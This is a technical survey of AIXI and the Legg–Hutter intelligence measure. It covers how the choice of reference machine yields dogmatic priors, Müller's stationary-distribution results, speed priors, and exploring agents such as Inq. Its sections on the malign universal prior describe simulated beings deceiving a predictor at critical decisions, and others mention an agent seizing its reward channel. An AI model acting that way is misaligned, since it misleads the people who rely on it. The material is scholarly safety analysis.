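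An agent that takes α and does nothing afterwards thus scores above 0.999. An agent that takes β scores below 0.001, even if it would go on to master every learnable task in the class. Leike notes that policies that act at random can score between these values. For example, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between α and β scores about one half.

Leike and Hutter use the same idea to make any AIXI fail. They choose an environment ν that sends the agent to hell if it takes AIXI's first action and to heaven if it takes any other. If ν has weight 1 − ε, AIXI scores at most ε, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 1 − ε. The argument depends only on AIXI's first action, so one can rig such a test against any agent whose first action is fixed.

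A test can also favour a policy. Leike and Hutter prove that for every computable policy, including "do nothing", and any chosen margin, there is a universal mixture under which the policy scores within that margin of the maximum. The heaven-or-hell test achieves this if α is the policy's first action, but then every policy that starts with α does almost equally well. Leike and Hutter instead use the dogmatic prior, which also penalises later departures from the policy. The maximum on a dogmatic test can be low, so a policy may come close to it without earning much reward.

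Their remaining result, "Some AIXIs are Stupid", keeps an ordinary test ξ but changes the agent's prior. The policy that minimises reward on ξ is uncomputable, but a table can hold its actions for the first 459 steps, and a strong enough dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow them. With a discount factor of 0.99, this AIXI scores within 0.01 of the lowest possible score on ξ, even though it gets the highest possible score on the test based on its own prior.

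### Optimal relative to a prior

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior. Other agents may still earn more in particular environments. The result is true for every reference machine, as long as AIXI's prior and the expected reward are both defined with the same one. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in algorithmic information theory prove only theorems that hold whichever universal machine one chooses. AIXI's optimality under its own prior is such a theorem, but whether AIXI is more intelligent than a robot that never moves depends on the choice of machine.

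Legg and Hutter made a stronger claim in 2007, citing a theorem of Hutter's as proof that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can. Leike writes that this theorem has caused great confusion because its original statement was not explicit about how the agent's histories arise. The theorem also requires a condition that AIXI's class of environments does not meet. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in that class.

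One can reply that an agent can only act on what it believes, and that Bayesian optimality never meant more than this. Legg and Hutter give an example that supports this reply. Someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player receives the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. After twelve rounds, an intelligent player says yes again, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A dim player who has missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in choosing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows, even if it turns out badly.

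The reply works for this player because they have twelve rounds of evidence and good reason to expect a simple pattern to continue. Legg and Hutter themselves say that an agent with too little experience must fall back on "good prior assumptions", but a universal prior need not be good in this sense.

A theory of decision works out what an agent with given beliefs should do, so dependence on the prior is not a defect in it. But a measure of intelligence has to compare agents with different beliefs, so there the dependence is a serious defect. *Universal Intelligence* lists objectivity among the measure's properties, but also acknowledges that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the reference machine. Legg and Hutter expected switching between simple machines to have only a minor effect for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter's results show that this does not hold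 for universal machines in general, but leave open whether it holds for some narrower group of simple ones.

Critics have also objected to the measure's weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to justify giving simple environments more weight. Genewein and colleagues mention choosing a different machine as a mild way to make the measure more relevant to the real world, and acknowledge that the choice may matter in practice.

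### Measuring the score on a real machine

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a test to find out how much the choice of reference machine matters. Their reference machine was BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, plus an added instruction that writes a random symbol. They generated random programs and ran each one as an environment, with the agent's actions as input and rewards and observations as output. Short programs come up more often, so the sampling itself weights the environments. To handle programs that never halt, they discarded any that needed more than 1,000 computation steps in a single cycle.

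Legg and Veness tested six agents, ranging from a random agent, through several standard learning algorithms, to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In episodes of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the order they had expected, with the random agent last and MC-AIXI first. In shorter episodes, MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn, while the other agents kept their order. An agent's rank can therefore depend on the length of the test even when the reference machine stays the same.

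Legg and Veness then changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, enlarged the observations, and swapped the order of observation and reward. The results stayed qualitatively the same. This is encouraging, but these machines are all closely related to BF, and Legg and Veness acknowledge that they have only one data point. They expect a machine resembling the programming language Lisp to favour agents that are good with lists, and one resembling Prolog to favour agents that are good with logical rules.

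Their test does block the heaven-or-hell trick. The first bit of each program determines whether to reverse the sign of all rewards, so every environment has an equally likely twin with the opposite rewards. If an irrevocable first action leads to heaven in one, it leads to hell in the other, and the two cancel out. This pairing gives the random agent a score of zero, but it would not stop a Lisp-like machine from giving extra weight to problems about lists.

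Legg and Veness also assumed that an agent as powerful as AIXI would score highly on any reference machine if it could first train on sample environments. This assumption fails for a dogmatic AIXI whose expected reward stays above its threshold throughout training, because the agent never departs from its policy.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) uses a far more complicated reference machine, a language model. Its test is a version of the C-test, an older intelligence test based on continuing sequences of symbols. A translation program that imitates a language model on BF would have to contain the model's weights or a way to regenerate them, so the invariance theorem gives only a weak guarantee that the two tests agree. Legg and Veness had already objected that the C-test is not interactive, so it leaves out exploration, which is where a bad prior does harm.

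### What a maximally intelligent agent would do

In some safety arguments, the premise is that a maximally intelligent agent would do X, and the conclusion is that a sufficiently intelligent machine will do X. If "intelligent" means having a high Legg–Hutter score, the premise is not well defined until we specify a reference machine. X could be seizing the reward channel or standing still, because a policy that does either can score close to the maximum under a suitable reference machine. With a finite lifetime and the indifference prior, every policy is maximally intelligent. Reassuring arguments, such as that a maximally intelligent agent would cooperate with people, also depend on the choice of reference machine.

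To close the gap, one must either prove that AIXI does X under every universal prior, or specify a set of priors and explain why the systems in question should resemble agents with those priors. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) discusses a similar task, proving structural properties of the Legg–Hutter measure, and suggests that any such property will either depend on the specific choices in the definition or be so general that it is weak. The same could be true of claims about AIXI's behavior, but on-policy convergence holds for every universal prior and is far from trivial.

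Even with a fixed prior, extending claims about AIXI to a "sufficiently intelligent" machine requires a separate argument. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum of intelligence, which increasingly powerful systems can approach. But an agent can come close to AIXI's score without behaving like AIXI. AIXI has to choose the best action after every history, whereas the score weights each history by its probability under ξ. If two policies differ only after one history with probability 2^(−100), their scores differ by at most 2^(−100). A robot whose camera has recorded a few hundred bits of random noise will almost certainly have a history less probable than that. Another agent could therefore match AIXI's score to thirty decimal places and still do the opposite of what AIXI would do after the robot's actual history.

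## Whether a natural reference machine would exclude bad priors

Nobody who wanted a useful agent would choose a machine on which 127 of every 128 programs punish the agent for leaving a fixed policy. But the argument that bad priors come from unnatural machines, and that AIXI would behave sensibly with a natural one, needs a definition of "natural". Defining a natural machine as one on which AIXI behaves well would assume the argument's conclusion. Leike and Hutter partly agree with the argument, since they hope their results will guide the search for a natural machine by showing what to avoid.

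Predictors face the same problem in a milder form. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) considers an observer who has seen a run of zeros. On a "natural" machine, a string of all zeros is simpler than one that switches to ones. On a "gruesome" machine the switching string is simpler, so an observer using that machine expects ones. Defenders of the theory answer that the predictions of all universal priors converge as data accumulate, so nobody needs to define which machines are gruesome. That answer does not work for AIXI, which has no invariance theorem, so the case for its good behaviour depends much more on finding such a definition.

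### Machines that simulate one another

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Markus Müller tried to derive natural machines from mathematics alone. If s is the result of a million coin tosses, an ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for it, so a random program prints s with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A bad machine could print s whenever the first bit of its program is 0, and otherwise run the remaining bits on the ordinary machine. Both machines are universal, but the bad one prints s with a probability of at least one half.

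Müller noticed that the bad machine is much harder to simulate than the ordinary one. The bad machine imitates the ordinary one after reading a single 1, whereas the ordinary machine needs the million bits of s to imitate the bad one. He used this difference to define a random walk among universal machines. It starts at any one of them, which reads one random bit. After reading it, the machine may behave like a different machine, and the walk moves to that one. If one of the two possible bits would lead to a non-universal machine, the walk takes the other bit.

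The walk goes from the bad machine to the ordinary one in a single step and rarely goes straight back. If the walk had a stationary distribution, it would spend a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, wherever it started. Müller wanted to use these shares as probabilities of machines and then average each string's probability over all machines, which would have removed the need to choose a single machine.

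Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. The proof uses a series of machines M₁, M₂, M₃, …, in which machine Mᵢ reads i bits and turns into an ordinary machine if they are all zeros, and into the next machine in the series otherwise. The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third, so the chance of never leaving is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 29 per cent. Since every universal machine can simulate M₁, the walk keeps returning to M₁ until it eventually enters the series and never leaves. Its long-run share of time at any given machine is therefore zero. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, because each machine in it mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

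His second proof shows why a better-designed walk would be unlikely to help. All outputs can be renamed by a reversible computable rule, such as exchanging zeros and ones. If machine A turns into machine B on reading a bit, the renamed A turns into the renamed B on reading the same bit, so the pattern of simulation stays the same. A stationary distribution would therefore give a string the same probability as every string that renaming can turn it into. There are infinitely many such strings, and their equal probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so each would have to be zero.

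Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, he fixes a machine U and a short string, and admits only machines that reset to U whenever the string appears in their input. The walk then keeps returning to U, but only because someone chose U. He also proved that each such set has renamed copies with an equally good distribution. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, since an object can always be described as a string in more than one way. For instance, a description of the state of a gas can list either the positions or the velocities of its particles first.

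This conclusion goes further than his theorems, but the renaming argument is a serious obstacle for an agent too. A renaming that exchanges the lowest and highest rewards after the agent has left some policy π turns a machine whose prior predicts hell for leaving π into one whose prior predicts heaven. If renaming works in the same way for machines that take actions as input, a criterion based only on which machines simulate which cannot distinguish the two.

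A workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, looked for a fix. Its follow-up note, also called *Stationary algorithmic probability*, points out that Müller's walk penalises machines that are hard to simulate, but not machines that are bad at simulating others. Changing the step probabilities can defeat the virus, but two participants proved that no stationary distribution exists for any walk that allows every direct step and treats renamed machines alike.

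One commenter thought the requirement to treat renamed machines alike was too strong, because the world should look different to someone who starts with a needlessly complicated machine. Another noted that a distribution does exist if the walk jumps to one chosen machine half the time. That distribution gives something like ordinary Kolmogorov complexity on the chosen machine, so the original problem of choosing a machine remains.

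### Short compilers

In 2005, Hutter suggested a more modest criterion, which starts from a familiar machine and accepts another only if the familiar machine can imitate it with a short compiler. Leike and Hutter add that one could also require a short compiler in the other direction, but they object that this only moves the choice to the familiar machine. The combined length of the two compilers is the same whichever machine one starts from, so an ordinary machine passes the test relative to a dogmatic one exactly when the dogmatic one passes relative to the ordinary one. The test can therefore show whether two machines are close, but not which of them is natural.

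The test excludes Müller's bad machine because its compiler must contain a million random bits. It allows a dogmatic machine with a simple policy, since the compilers in both directions are short.

The same difficulty would remain even in the smaller sets where Müller's method works. He proved that if machine C can simulate machine D with a compiler of k bits, D's probability is at least 2^(−k) times C's. Suppose an ordinary machine needs 100 bits to simulate the dogmatic one, which needs 7 bits to simulate the ordinary one. The dogmatic machine's probability could then be anything from 2^(−100) to 128 times that of the ordinary machine. (Müller's machines take no actions, but the inequality depends only on compiler lengths.)

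Averaging over all machines with positive weights does not avoid the choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that such averages produce the same class of priors as single machines do. Someone still has to choose the weights, and for any bad prior, some set of weights reproduces it.

One could instead count a Turing machine's states and symbols and choose the smallest universal one. This requires a reason to count the parts of Turing machines rather than the rules of cellular automata, which can also carry out any computation. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes the universe itself as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. This would settle the choice for everyone in the same universe, but it bases the prior on facts that an agent would normally have to learn. Nobody has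 shown that the resulting prior favours environments in which AIXI explores sensibly, either.

### Ordinary programming languages

People who speak of a "natural" reference machine usually mean a language such as Python or Lisp. Nobody has proved whether AIXI behaves well or badly with the prior of any such language.

There is some reason to think a natural reference machine would exclude dogmatic priors. The dogmatic machine gives most of the weight to punished versions of environments, which stop all rewards once the agent departs from a policy π. In an ordinary language, a program needs extra code to check each action against π and stop the rewards. If this code takes 50 bits, the punished version of a program has only 2^(−50) of the original's weight. Code that gives full reward after a departure would take about as many bits, so the incentives to follow π and to depart from it would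 nearly cancel. A strong dogma about a particular policy would then require an unlikely coincidence.

Small biases arise much more easily. BF, the language of Legg and Veness's intelligence test, starts with a zero in every memory cell, so printing a 0 takes one instruction and printing a 1 takes two. If each of BF's eight instructions is encoded in three bits, the program for "B pays 1" could be three bits longer than the program for "B pays nothing", where B is the untried slot machine from the earlier example. The odds that B pays 1 would then be 1 to 8. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would still try B, but an agent with a factor of 0.8 would never try it, because it needs odds better than 1 to 5. AIXI also weighs all the other programs that fit its history, so this calculation does not establish what AIXI would do.

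Those other programs make a proof difficult in either direction. To show that AIXI explores sensibly with Python's prior, one would have to add up the weights of all programs consistent with a history and compare the rewards they predict for an untried action. No program can compute this sum exactly, and the proof would have to cover every relevant history.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that there is no agreed formal definition of a natural machine, and suggests giving the predictor background knowledge first. If this includes all of science, there is already so much data that the choice of machine hardly affects the next prediction. The method works less well for an agent. A dogmatic AIXI could learn physics and chemistry by reading a whole library without departing from π, but it would expect a bad outcome from leaving π as strongly as before.

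*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recommends that everyone settle on one reference machine as a "Schelling point", an option that people expect others to choose too. Individuals could keep their preferred languages and supply the interpreters separately. With a suitable machine, the constants in the paper's generalisation bounds stay small, and the exact choice has little effect on those bounds. An agreed machine would also make results about AIXI easier to compare, but agreement is not evidence that an agent using that machine would be safe.

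### Is the choice arbitrary?

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because what it recommends depends on the reference machine. But Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, wrote in 2026 that Solomonoff's prior is "not an arbitrary choice" and follows from first principles in algorithmic information theory. The two statements are compatible if those principles justify using some universal prior but leave open which one. *Realism about the external world* points out that mathematicians can define the whole class of universal priors without mentioning Turing machines, but AIXI needs a single prior from that class, which includes the bad ones.

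Tom Sterkenburg, a philosopher of science, doubts that the principles justify even that much. Supporters often present universal priors as a mathematical form of Occam's razor, because they give short programs more weight and their forecasts converge on the truth. Sterkenburg objects that one can describe the same class of priors as mixtures of all hypotheses in the effective class, with any positive weights that a program can approximate from below. The forecasts converge because the mixture includes the true hypothesis, whether or not the weights favour anything people would call simple.

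He also showed that the definition does not need a fair coin. A biased coin, or any other computable source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, can generate the random programs instead, and the class of priors across all suitable universal machines stays the same. A fair coin therefore does not make the prior impartial, because the choice of machine can reintroduce any bias the coin avoids. His criticism concerns prediction, where convergence eventually makes up for an odd starting point, but AIXI has no such correction for actions it never tries.

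Solomonoff considered the dependence on the reference machine an advantage. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, he found an objective universal machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information. On this subjectivist view, the machine encodes what an observer already knows, so different observers should use different machines. A designer who does not believe that moving a robot leads to hell therefore has no reason to choose a machine that makes this outcome probable.

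This is a good reason to reject the dogmatic machine once someone has pointed out what it does, but it is less useful for checking a machine that looks harmless. A universal prior assigns probabilities to the outcomes of every action in every possible history, and nobody can compare them all with the designer's beliefs.

Another subjectivist reading treats the weights as a measure of how much one cares about each possible world, not how likely it is. On this reading, a dogmatic agent cares almost entirely about worlds that punish disobedience, which is not a mistake about the facts. The agent might therefore not be irrational, but it would be no safer for the people it affects.

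### The argument that ordinary priors are malign

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that there is reason to distrust even the prior of an ordinary programming language. Some short programs describe whole universes with intelligent inhabitants, who might deliberately influence the predictions of anyone who uses the prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* later expanded the argument with examples. "Malign" here means that parts of the prior work against its user, although nobody put them there on purpose.

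Suppose that someone uses a universal prior to predict what a camera will record, and makes important decisions based on the predictions. The argument then needs five premises:

1. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent beings evolve. The prior charges for the length of a program but not for its running time, so a few simple laws can run for as long as this takes. Every universal machine has such programs, but the machine determines how short they are.
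2. Some of these beings want to influence other universes and realise that people there may rely on universal priors. Whether they want this does not depend on the reference machine. To succeed, though, they have to guess which machine the people use.
3. The beings can control the program's output. A program that simulates a universe also needs a rule for which part of it to print, such as the state of one particular region. The beings can look for a region that a short rule would pick out and write their message there. The length of the rule depends on the machine.
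4. Their program has at least a substantial share of the weight of the intended program, which simulates the user's universe and prints what the camera sees. This premise depends most on the machine, because it compares the lengths of two programs.
5. The beings copy the camera's record until an important decision and then print something false that benefits them. The machine has no bearing on whether they would do this, but the user must rely on the prediction.

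The prior could favor either the intended program or its rival. Suppose, with invented figures, that each needs 400 bits for its laws of physics. The intended program needs another 300 to find the camera, while the rival needs only 50 to find its output region, because its inhabitants chose one that is easy to find. The inhabitants do not know which camera to imitate, so they divide their efforts among many targets. If there are 2^200 equally important targets, this adds the equivalent of 200 bits to the rival's length. The rival then needs 650 bits against 700, so it gets 2^50 times the weight of the intended program. With 2^300 targets, it would need 750 bits and get only 2^(−50) times the intended program's weight.

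Supporters of the argument think the inhabitants have an advantage because they can work out which predictions are important, while the intended program would need extra bits to single out an important camera. The inhabitants can also use the fact that someone chose the prior to guess which machine that person picked.

A natural machine could make the guess easier, because a language simple and obvious enough for everyone to agree on may also be obvious to beings in other universes. An eccentric machine does not reliably protect the user either, since, as Xu explains, the inhabitants can look for users whose prior happens to give the inhabitants' universe a short description. Only a machine that already contains much of the user's physics, or the location of the camera, would clearly favour the intended program.

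The bound on prediction errors still holds, however many hostile programs the prior contains. If the true sequence has a program of 700 bits, a predictor makes at most about 970 wrong guesses in total. But the beings would try to choose when those errors happen, and a single error could do serious harm if it affects a decision about whether to launch a weapon or run unknown code.

The bound protects an agent like AIXI even less. Hostile beings could send ordinary percepts while the agent follows a policy they like, then stop all rewards once it deviates. Their program would then act like a dogmatic prior, even if nobody had chosen a strange reference machine. To have this effect, it would have to outweigh both the ordinary programs and any rival programs that predict a reward for leaving the same policy.

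### Replies to the malign-prior argument

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that, because universal priors are uncomputable, beings inside a program cannot run one or simulate anyone else who does. It is therefore unclear what it would mean for them to search for universes where people use one.

Beings in a simulated universe might not need to run AIXI exactly, because they could prove theorems about it, as people do. The objection is stronger against detailed control, which requires knowing what a particular user will predict at a particular moment. A commenter on *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* replies that there are nearly always faster and slower ways to solve the same problem. He accepts that a hostile program must contain a more efficient method of prediction than the procedure searching through programs. Whether a large enough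 efficiency gap exists for a realistic predictor is an open question.

Hostile programs may also push the prediction in opposite directions. One simulated civilisation may want the next bit to be 1, while another in an equally short program wants it to be 0. Both would influence the predictor, but the net effect could be small, or could favour whichever bit more civilisations want. Nobody has worked out the net effect. The argument also assumes that someone actually bases decisions on such a prior.

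Cole Wyeth, who studies AIXI and is one of Genewein's co-authors, doubted early on that the problem would matter in practice. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, he explains his intuition that if correct inference from a universal prior suggests it may be in a simulation whose operators will interfere, its users should take that possibility seriously too. The interference would then be something to predict rather than an attack on the prior. He writes that he partly changed his mind at a conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University.

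The intuition that a natural reference machine would exclude bad priors is sound if the prior's weights are the ones its user ought to have, but those weights come from program lengths on a chosen machine. Someone may consider a simulation with hostile operators very unlikely, yet find that it has a high weight in Python merely because the simulation's laws are short to write down. They must then change either their beliefs or the machine, and the mathematics does not determine which.

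### Penalising running time

Since the malign-prior argument relies on programs that run for a very long time, an obvious remedy is to penalise programs for running time as well as length. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed such a speed prior in 2002. Others penalise memory instead. In a simple speed prior, a program of l bits that needs t steps to produce the data so far gets a weight of 2^(−l)/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit does. Genewein and colleagues mention speed priors as a way to make AIXI computable, though still impractical.

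A program that simulates a universe for 2^100 steps to produce intelligent life would receive a 100-bit penalty. In the invented example, this raises the hostile program's total from 650 bits to 750, above the intended program's 700. But the intended program also simulates a universe with a long history, so its penalty could be just as large. A speed prior would favour quick approximations that predict the camera's data without simulating everything since the Big Bang. It removes the advantage of running simple laws for a very long time, but hostile reasoning could still survive inside a fast approximation if it helped to predict the data.

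A speed prior also weakens the objection from uncomputability, because beings in another universe could in principle calculate it. They would have to do so with little computation, since the prior penalizes the program that contains them for every step of their calculation. This makes the required gap in efficiency harder to achieve but does not prove it impossible.

This protection weakens the guarantees. The argument that bounded the errors of Solomonoff's predictor still works, but the bound now depends on the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. If the true program needs n² steps to print n bits, the first million bits take 10^12 steps, which adds about 40 bits to that sum and allows up to 55 more wrong guesses. The logarithm keeps growing as the sequence gets longer, so the total number of errors no longer has a fixed limit.

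Penalizing running time also does not rule out the original dogmatic prior. Before the agent departs from π, a punishing environment only has to run the ordinary program and check the agent's actions against π. After a departure, it gives zero reward forever, which is about the fastest thing an environment can do. Suppose the check doubles the running time. On the machine with 127 punishing beginnings out of 128, the odds in favour of hell then fall from 127:1 to about 64:1. The most the agent can expect from leaving π rises from about 0.008 to about 0.016, and one more bit of bias in the machine brings it back to about 0.008.

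## Exploration that overrides the prior, and what it risks

Since nobody has found a criterion that picks out good reference machines, another approach is to accept whatever prior the agent has and make it explore even when exploring lowers expected reward under that prior. Judging such an agent requires a standard of success that doesn't depend on a prior. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proposed two such standards in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*.

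### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Both standards are defined using the agent's shortfall, which is the best value attainable from the current history minus the value of the agent's own policy from that history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if its shortfall tends to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its average shortfall over the first n steps tends to zero as n grows. If the environment or the agent involves chance, this convergence must occur with probability 1.

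Weak optimality allows infinitely many mistakes as long as they become rare. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and an otherwise perfect agent loses a full reward at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Its shortfall is at least 0.01 at each of those steps, so it is not strongly optimal, but its average shortfall tends to zero.

Neither definition mentions weights. An agent has to do well in each environment of the class, however improbable some reference machine makes it.

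### Why AIXI stops exploring

In papers from 2010 and 2013, Orseau refuted Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of the 2010 proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring, and the result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior, so on their account even a well-chosen prior fails. Meulemans and colleagues instead attribute the failure to a badly chosen prior, which is true of the dogmatic prior.

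*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of how a Bayesian agent can stop exploring. Lever A always gives a reward of 1/2. Lever B gives no reward until some unknown step and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to B never giving a reward, 1/4 to B giving rewards from step 0, 1/12 from step 1, 1/24 from step 2, and so on. The discount factor is 0.9.

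At step 0, trying B once and returning to A if it fails is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59. Staying with A is worth 0.5, so the agent explores. Now suppose it tries B at step 100 and gets nothing. This eliminates every hypothesis in which B would already give reward, and the probability that B never gives reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent returns to A. As with the two slot machines, pulling A reveals nothing about B, so the agent never tries B again.

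If B never gives reward, the agent therefore tries it for the last time at some step L. But its class also contains the environment in which B starts giving reward at step L + 1. The agent sees the same percepts there and behaves in the same way, so it receives 1/2 per step forever when it could receive 1. Its average shortfall tends to 1/2, so it fails both the weak and the strong standard. AIXI's class contains far more environments than this agent's, so the example illustrates Orseau's idea without proving his theorem.

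The prior in this example is reasonable. The agent explores when exploration looks worthwhile and gives up after enough disappointing results, as a sensible person might.

### What no agent can achieve

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy, Bayesian or not, can be strongly optimal under any computable discount function. Suppose that "up" gives a reward of 1/2, "down" gives 0 and the discount factor is 0.99. The next 29 steps then account for just over a quarter of the remaining discount weight. An agent about to choose down 29 times in a row has a value of at most 0.37, well below the 0.5 it could have. A strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often, so after some step T it never does it again.

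A second environment is identical except that, after step T, 29 consecutive downs unlock a reward of 1 for every later down. A deterministic agent gets the same percepts in both environments, so it takes the same actions and never unlocks the reward. Its value stays at or below 0.5, while choosing down from now on is worth about 0.75.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) explains how random choices avoid this problem. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t will explore infinitely often, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, yet its chance of exploring at each step shrinks to zero. Value is an expectation over these random choices, so a small chance of losing reward to an experiment barely lowers it.

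No computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in all computable environments, because an environment can run the policy and give a reward only when the agent does something else. Lattimore and Hutter point out that this adversarial environment is about as complex as the policy, and that the world does not generally seem adversarial. They left open whether a computable policy with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal, but thought it unlikely. Cohen and colleagues report that a small change to the proof shows that such policies cannot be strongly optimal.

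The other limit concerns patience, since no deterministic policy is weakly optimal under the discount weights 1/(t(t + 1)). With these weights, half of the weight that remains at step t falls on the next t steps. To find out whether giving up reward for a long time leads to more reward later, the agent would have to explore from step t to step 2t, which is half of its life up to step 2t. Its average shortfall does not vanish if it keeps doing this, but if it stops, it will fail in an environment that rewards another such period of exploration. In ergodic Markov decision processes, by contrast, AIXI needed a growing horizon to succeed.

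### Agents that keep exploring

Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments under geometric discounting. It keeps a list of these environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At each step t it also has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t steps. It takes only about a hundred of these random actions in its first million steps.

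The agent changes its model only finitely often, because it never returns to a model it has rejected and the true environment has a finite position on the list. If its final model were wrong in a way that mattered, some exploratory burst would eventually happen to match the best plan in the true environment and expose the error. Reordering the list may therefore delay success but can't prevent it.

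BayesExp, introduced by Lattimore and Hutter and later revised by Leike, adds exploration to a Bayesian agent. The agent usually maximises expected reward under its mixture. When it expects to learn more from exploring than a threshold that falls over time, it spends a period following the plan it expects to change its beliefs the most. If the prior has finite entropy, so that there is only a finite amount to learn, these periods become rarer and the agent is weakly optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones.

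Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing among slot machines, draws one environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs. The agent acts optimally for that environment for a while and then draws again. The true environment's probability never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it. If a false environment predicts higher reward, the agent will at some point draw that one too, act on it and find that the reward doesn't come.

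Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that the value of a Thompson sampling agent converges to the optimum "in mean" in any countable class of environments that contains the true one. That is, the agent's expected shortfall at step t, averaged over possible histories, tends to zero. In a single run, the agent may still fall well short of the optimum infinitely often, provided that the probability of doing so at step t tends to zero.

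An optimistic agent acts as if it were in the most favourable environment it has not ruled out. Cohen and colleagues note that this gives weak optimality only in a restricted set of environments. The full class always contains another environment that fits the history and gives full reward for some untried plan, so the agent could keep trying such plans forever.

The 2019 agent, Inq (short for "inquisitive reinforcement learner"), is strongly optimal with probability 1 in all computable environments, as long as its effective horizon stays bounded. At every step it considers exploratory expeditions of every length m, including those it has already begun. It takes the next action of an expedition with a probability proportional to the information it expects from the whole expedition, capped at 1/(m²(m + 1)). To complete a ten-step expedition, it must choose to continue ten separate times. If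 it committed to long expeditions in advance, its value would repeatedly drop sharply.

Linking exploration to information solves a problem with simpler random rules. If some feature of the world is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent that explores with probability 1/t has about a 29 per cent chance of missing every opportunity to see it. Inq's chance of exploring does not fade while there is something left to learn.

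| Agent | How it decides to explore | Environments | Sense of optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | Random bursts | Deterministic and computable | Weak, with probability 1 |
| Optimistic agent | Fixed rule | Restricted classes | Weak |
| BayesExp | Fixed threshold rule | All computable | Weak, with probability 1 |
| Thompson sampling | Random draws from its beliefs | Any countable class containing the true one | In mean |
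| Inq | Randomly, according to expected information | All computable, with a bounded horizon | Strong, with probability 1 |

Cohen and colleagues tested Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling on grids with a single reward dispenser, averaging results over 50 simulations. All three did about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid. On a 20 × 20 grid, Thompson sampling fell behind, probably because it moved at random whenever it sampled an environment whose dispenser was too far away to reach within its six-step planning horizon.

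These agents also overcome the dogmatic prior, which makes the idle robot 99 per cent sure that moving leads to hell. With Thompson sampling, the robot draws an ordinary environment about once in every 100 draws, and it then moves if moving is best there. With Inq, if one move would reveal whether hell awaits, the expected information gain is about 0.056 nats and stays the same while the robot is idle. With the scaling constant of 1 that Cohen and colleagues used in their experiments, the robot has at least a 5.6 per cent chance of moving at each step, so it moves within about 18 steps on average.

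If the ordinary mixture starts with a weight of one in a billion, the same calculation gives a wait of up to about 46 million steps. The reference machine still affects how long the robot stands still, but it can no longer make the robot do so forever. Inq's guarantee holds for every prior that has finite entropy and assigns each environment positive weight. Cohen and colleagues meet the entropy condition by making the standard weights fall slightly faster as complexity increases.

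Such agents do not contradict Orseau's result, even though Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy is "self-optimising" in a class, AIXI is too. A self-optimising policy must approach the best value on every infinite history, including histories full of actions it would never take. As Lattimore and Hutter explain, their agent has to choose its own actions to learn what it needs, so it is not self-optimising and the 2002 theorem does not extend its success to AIXI.

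### An agent that must try everything

An agent that explores regardless of its prior will try things it has good reason to avoid. Cohen and colleagues proved that, unless the true environment brings near-perfect reward, a strongly optimal agent eventually either makes any given event happen or finds it inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then with probability 1 the agent will be either destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated".

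An event is accessible if there are infinitely many recognisable occasions on which some fixed, computable plan of limited length would cause it with at least some fixed probability. An agent is incapacitated if it runs out of such occasions to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues use the word "incapacitated" because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose every means of destroying itself without losing most of its other abilities.

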